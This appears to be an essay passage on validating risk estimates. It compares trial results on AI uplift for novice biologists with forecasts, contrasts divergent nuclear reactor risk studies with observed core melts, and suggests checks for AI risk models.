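There is evidence that people often fail to get the best from AI systems, even when the systems do what they are asked. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compares novices who worked through eight sets of computer-based biology problems, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Those with AI were 4.2 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9), but the models alone often did better than the novices using them. A trial with human users can therefore understate how much the same models would help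 someone who used them well.

### Novices in a laboratory

A much larger gap appears between solving biology problems on a screen and doing the work by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had access to the models.

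The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. The researchers had made an assumption about this outcome when planning the trial, and a companion study had asked experts and superforecasters to predict it.

| Completed the central tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 |
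| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecast implied that about 21 of the 77 people with AI would succeed, but only four did, compared with five of the 76 without AI. This is strong evidence that the forecasters underestimated the difficulty of laboratory work. It is weaker evidence about whether AI helps, because so few people in either group succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

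Other results suggest that AI gave some help. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, the share of people who reached the step was also higher in the AI group. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval ranges from a 26% lower chance of success to more than double the chance.

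Even this uncertain result can inform a risk model. Righetti's bioterrorism estimate started from a hypothetical trial in which AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus. In the real trial, the difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −10 to +7. An effect as large as Righetti supposed therefore looks unlikely for these participants and models, but it remains possible for trained graduates or the much stronger models released since. The real participants also had an easier job in some respects, since they didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out the tasks as one continuous project.

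The two biology studies show why a model should not use one figure for AI's help at every step. Suppose an attack has one step on a computer and one in a laboratory, and AI makes success 4.2 times as likely at the first step and 1.4 times as likely at the second. The whole attack is then about 5.9 times as likely to succeed. An assessor who applied the computer figure to both steps would get 17.6, three times the correct figure.

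Experts can also underestimate AI progress. Respondents to Halstead and Righetti's survey on computer worms estimated when a dangerous capability would arrive, and the researchers now consider those dates too late. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. So experts may expect too much from novices using today's AI and too little from the next generation of systems. An assessor can't correct both errors by adjusting every estimate in the same direction, and has no reason to expect them to cancel out.

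### Different teams, similar plants

Older industries have had more time to test how reliable their risk figures are, for example by having several teams assess the same plant. European researchers did this with ammonia storage plants, most recently in the ASSURANCE project, which ended in the early 2000s. Seven teams analysed one site separately, and their frequency estimates for the same accidents differed by orders of magnitude.

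American reactors provided an unplanned version of this test. *Failing the Grade* (Lochbaum, 2000), a report for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, compared the risk studies of reactors with nearly identical designs. The Callaway plant in Missouri and the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas were built from the same blueprints, but Callaway's study estimated the likelihood of core damage from a flood in a room of electrical equipment at ten times Wolf Creek's figure. For a small pipe break, the two estimates differed by a factor of 20.

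The studies also ranked the dangers differently. The small pipe break was the fifth most likely cause of core damage at Callaway and the eighteenth at Wolf Creek, so managers using different studies might have chosen different equipment to improve. Lochbaum attributes the differences to the analysts' methods and assumptions. Even the definition of core damage varied from plant to plant. For another pair of similar plants, in Tennessee, the first estimate of the likelihood of an accident was 13 times as high at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, but later calculations reduced the ratio to two.

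However, the overall figures for two neighbouring reactors at Indian Point in New York differed by only 27%, which is small for this kind of study. The NRC had no formal standard for these assessments when Lochbaum wrote. The industry has since adopted one, which should have reduced differences caused by definitions and methods. AI risk modelling has no such standard, so large differences between two teams' figures would not be surprising.

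### Predicted and observed core melts

Comparing predictions with what happened is a stronger test than checking whether two teams agree, since both teams can be wrong. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. The world's power reactors have since reached a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, so at that rate we would expect about one melt. Cores melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, at Chernobyl in 1986 and in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

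Whether this refutes the estimate depends on what we count. If core melts occur independently at the study's rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the probabilities in the last column:

| What we count | Number | Expected number | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melted cores worldwide | 5 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 1 | 8% |
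| Accidents worldwide, without Chernobyl | 2 | About 1 | 26% |
| Accidents in the United States | 1 | 0.25 | 22% |

The calculation in the first row treats the three Fukushima reactors as independent although one tsunami disabled them all, so its apparent refutation of the study is unreliable. The second row avoids that mistake. One reason to prefer the third row is that Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design very different from the two American ones that the study analysed. The last row is the closest to what the study was meant to predict, and one accident in about 5,000 years of American reactor operation is compatible with the study's estimate, but also with a rate several times higher.

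Defenders of modern risk assessment add that plants became safer after each accident, so the historical rate overstates today's risk. That is a good objection to using the record as a forecast, but it doesn't justify an old estimate, which was supposed to describe the plants before those improvements.

Critics reply that the calculations leave out known causes of accidents. Lochbaum points out that the studies assumed plants had no design errors, although operators reported 3,540 between 1985 and 1994, about one a day. At a 1999 briefing, the NRC's head of research, Ashok Thadani, called this "a recognized weakness". He said this was because a plant either has a design error or does not, so the error is not a random event that an analyst can give a probability. But an analyst who doesn't know whether a plant has an error can still express that doubt as a probability, meaning a degree of confidence.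 AI assessors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a test score as exact or allow for the chance that it understates the system's ability.

Lochbaum also cites a government laboratory's review of 20 reactor incidents. On average, people's actions contributed more than 90% of the added risk in those incidents, whereas risk studies attributed only 5–8% of total risk to people's actions. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the laboratory started from incidents in which something had already gone wrong. Still, it supports his view that the studies' assumptions about human performance were too optimistic.

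### Checks that are possible now

AI risk modellers can't yet make even the rough comparison available for reactors, because the catastrophes in their models have not happened, but they can check parts of a model. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the estimate for a single step with the result of a randomised trial, a comparison that the laboratory study made possible. Murray and colleagues want to publish their predictions before such trials begin, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

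Some predictions can also be compared with records of real attacks. Murray and colleagues use one of their models to predict a substantial rise in ransomware attacks that also threaten to publish the stolen data, once AI systems can solve every task in BountyBench. They expect security companies to notice the rise. If it didn't appear, the modellers would have to find out which estimate was wrong. A rise would support the prediction, but it could have another cause, since attackers' tools and companies' defences change at the same time. Recording the abilities of both commercial and freely downloadable AI models at each date would make the cause easier to identify.

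A modeller can do a sensitivity analysis, varying one input at a time, without any new data. Suppose the estimated loss ranges from $8 million to $12 million a year as the chance of detection changes, but from $2 million to $40 million as the number of attackers changes. The modeller should then look for better evidence about the number of attackers. The human experts also disagreed most about this kind of figure.

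A similar check shows whether a ranking is stable. The modeller can run the model nine times, using one expert's estimates each time, and see whether the same safeguard always prevents the most harm. If the order changes from run to run, as it did between Callaway and Wolf Creek, the ranking is no more reliable than the total. Comparing separate teams' models tests more of the assumptions, as long as the teams don't share inputs.

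None of these checks can confirm the frequency of a rare catastrophe. A model can have stable rankings and accurate figures for several steps, yet be wrong about how many people would attempt an attack. Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens doesn't help much either. Righetti estimated the annual chance of a deliberate epidemic at 0.15% without AI and 1% with it. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 98.5% at the lower rate and 90% at the higher one, so a decade without one would barely favour either estimate, even though the higher is nearly seven times the lower.
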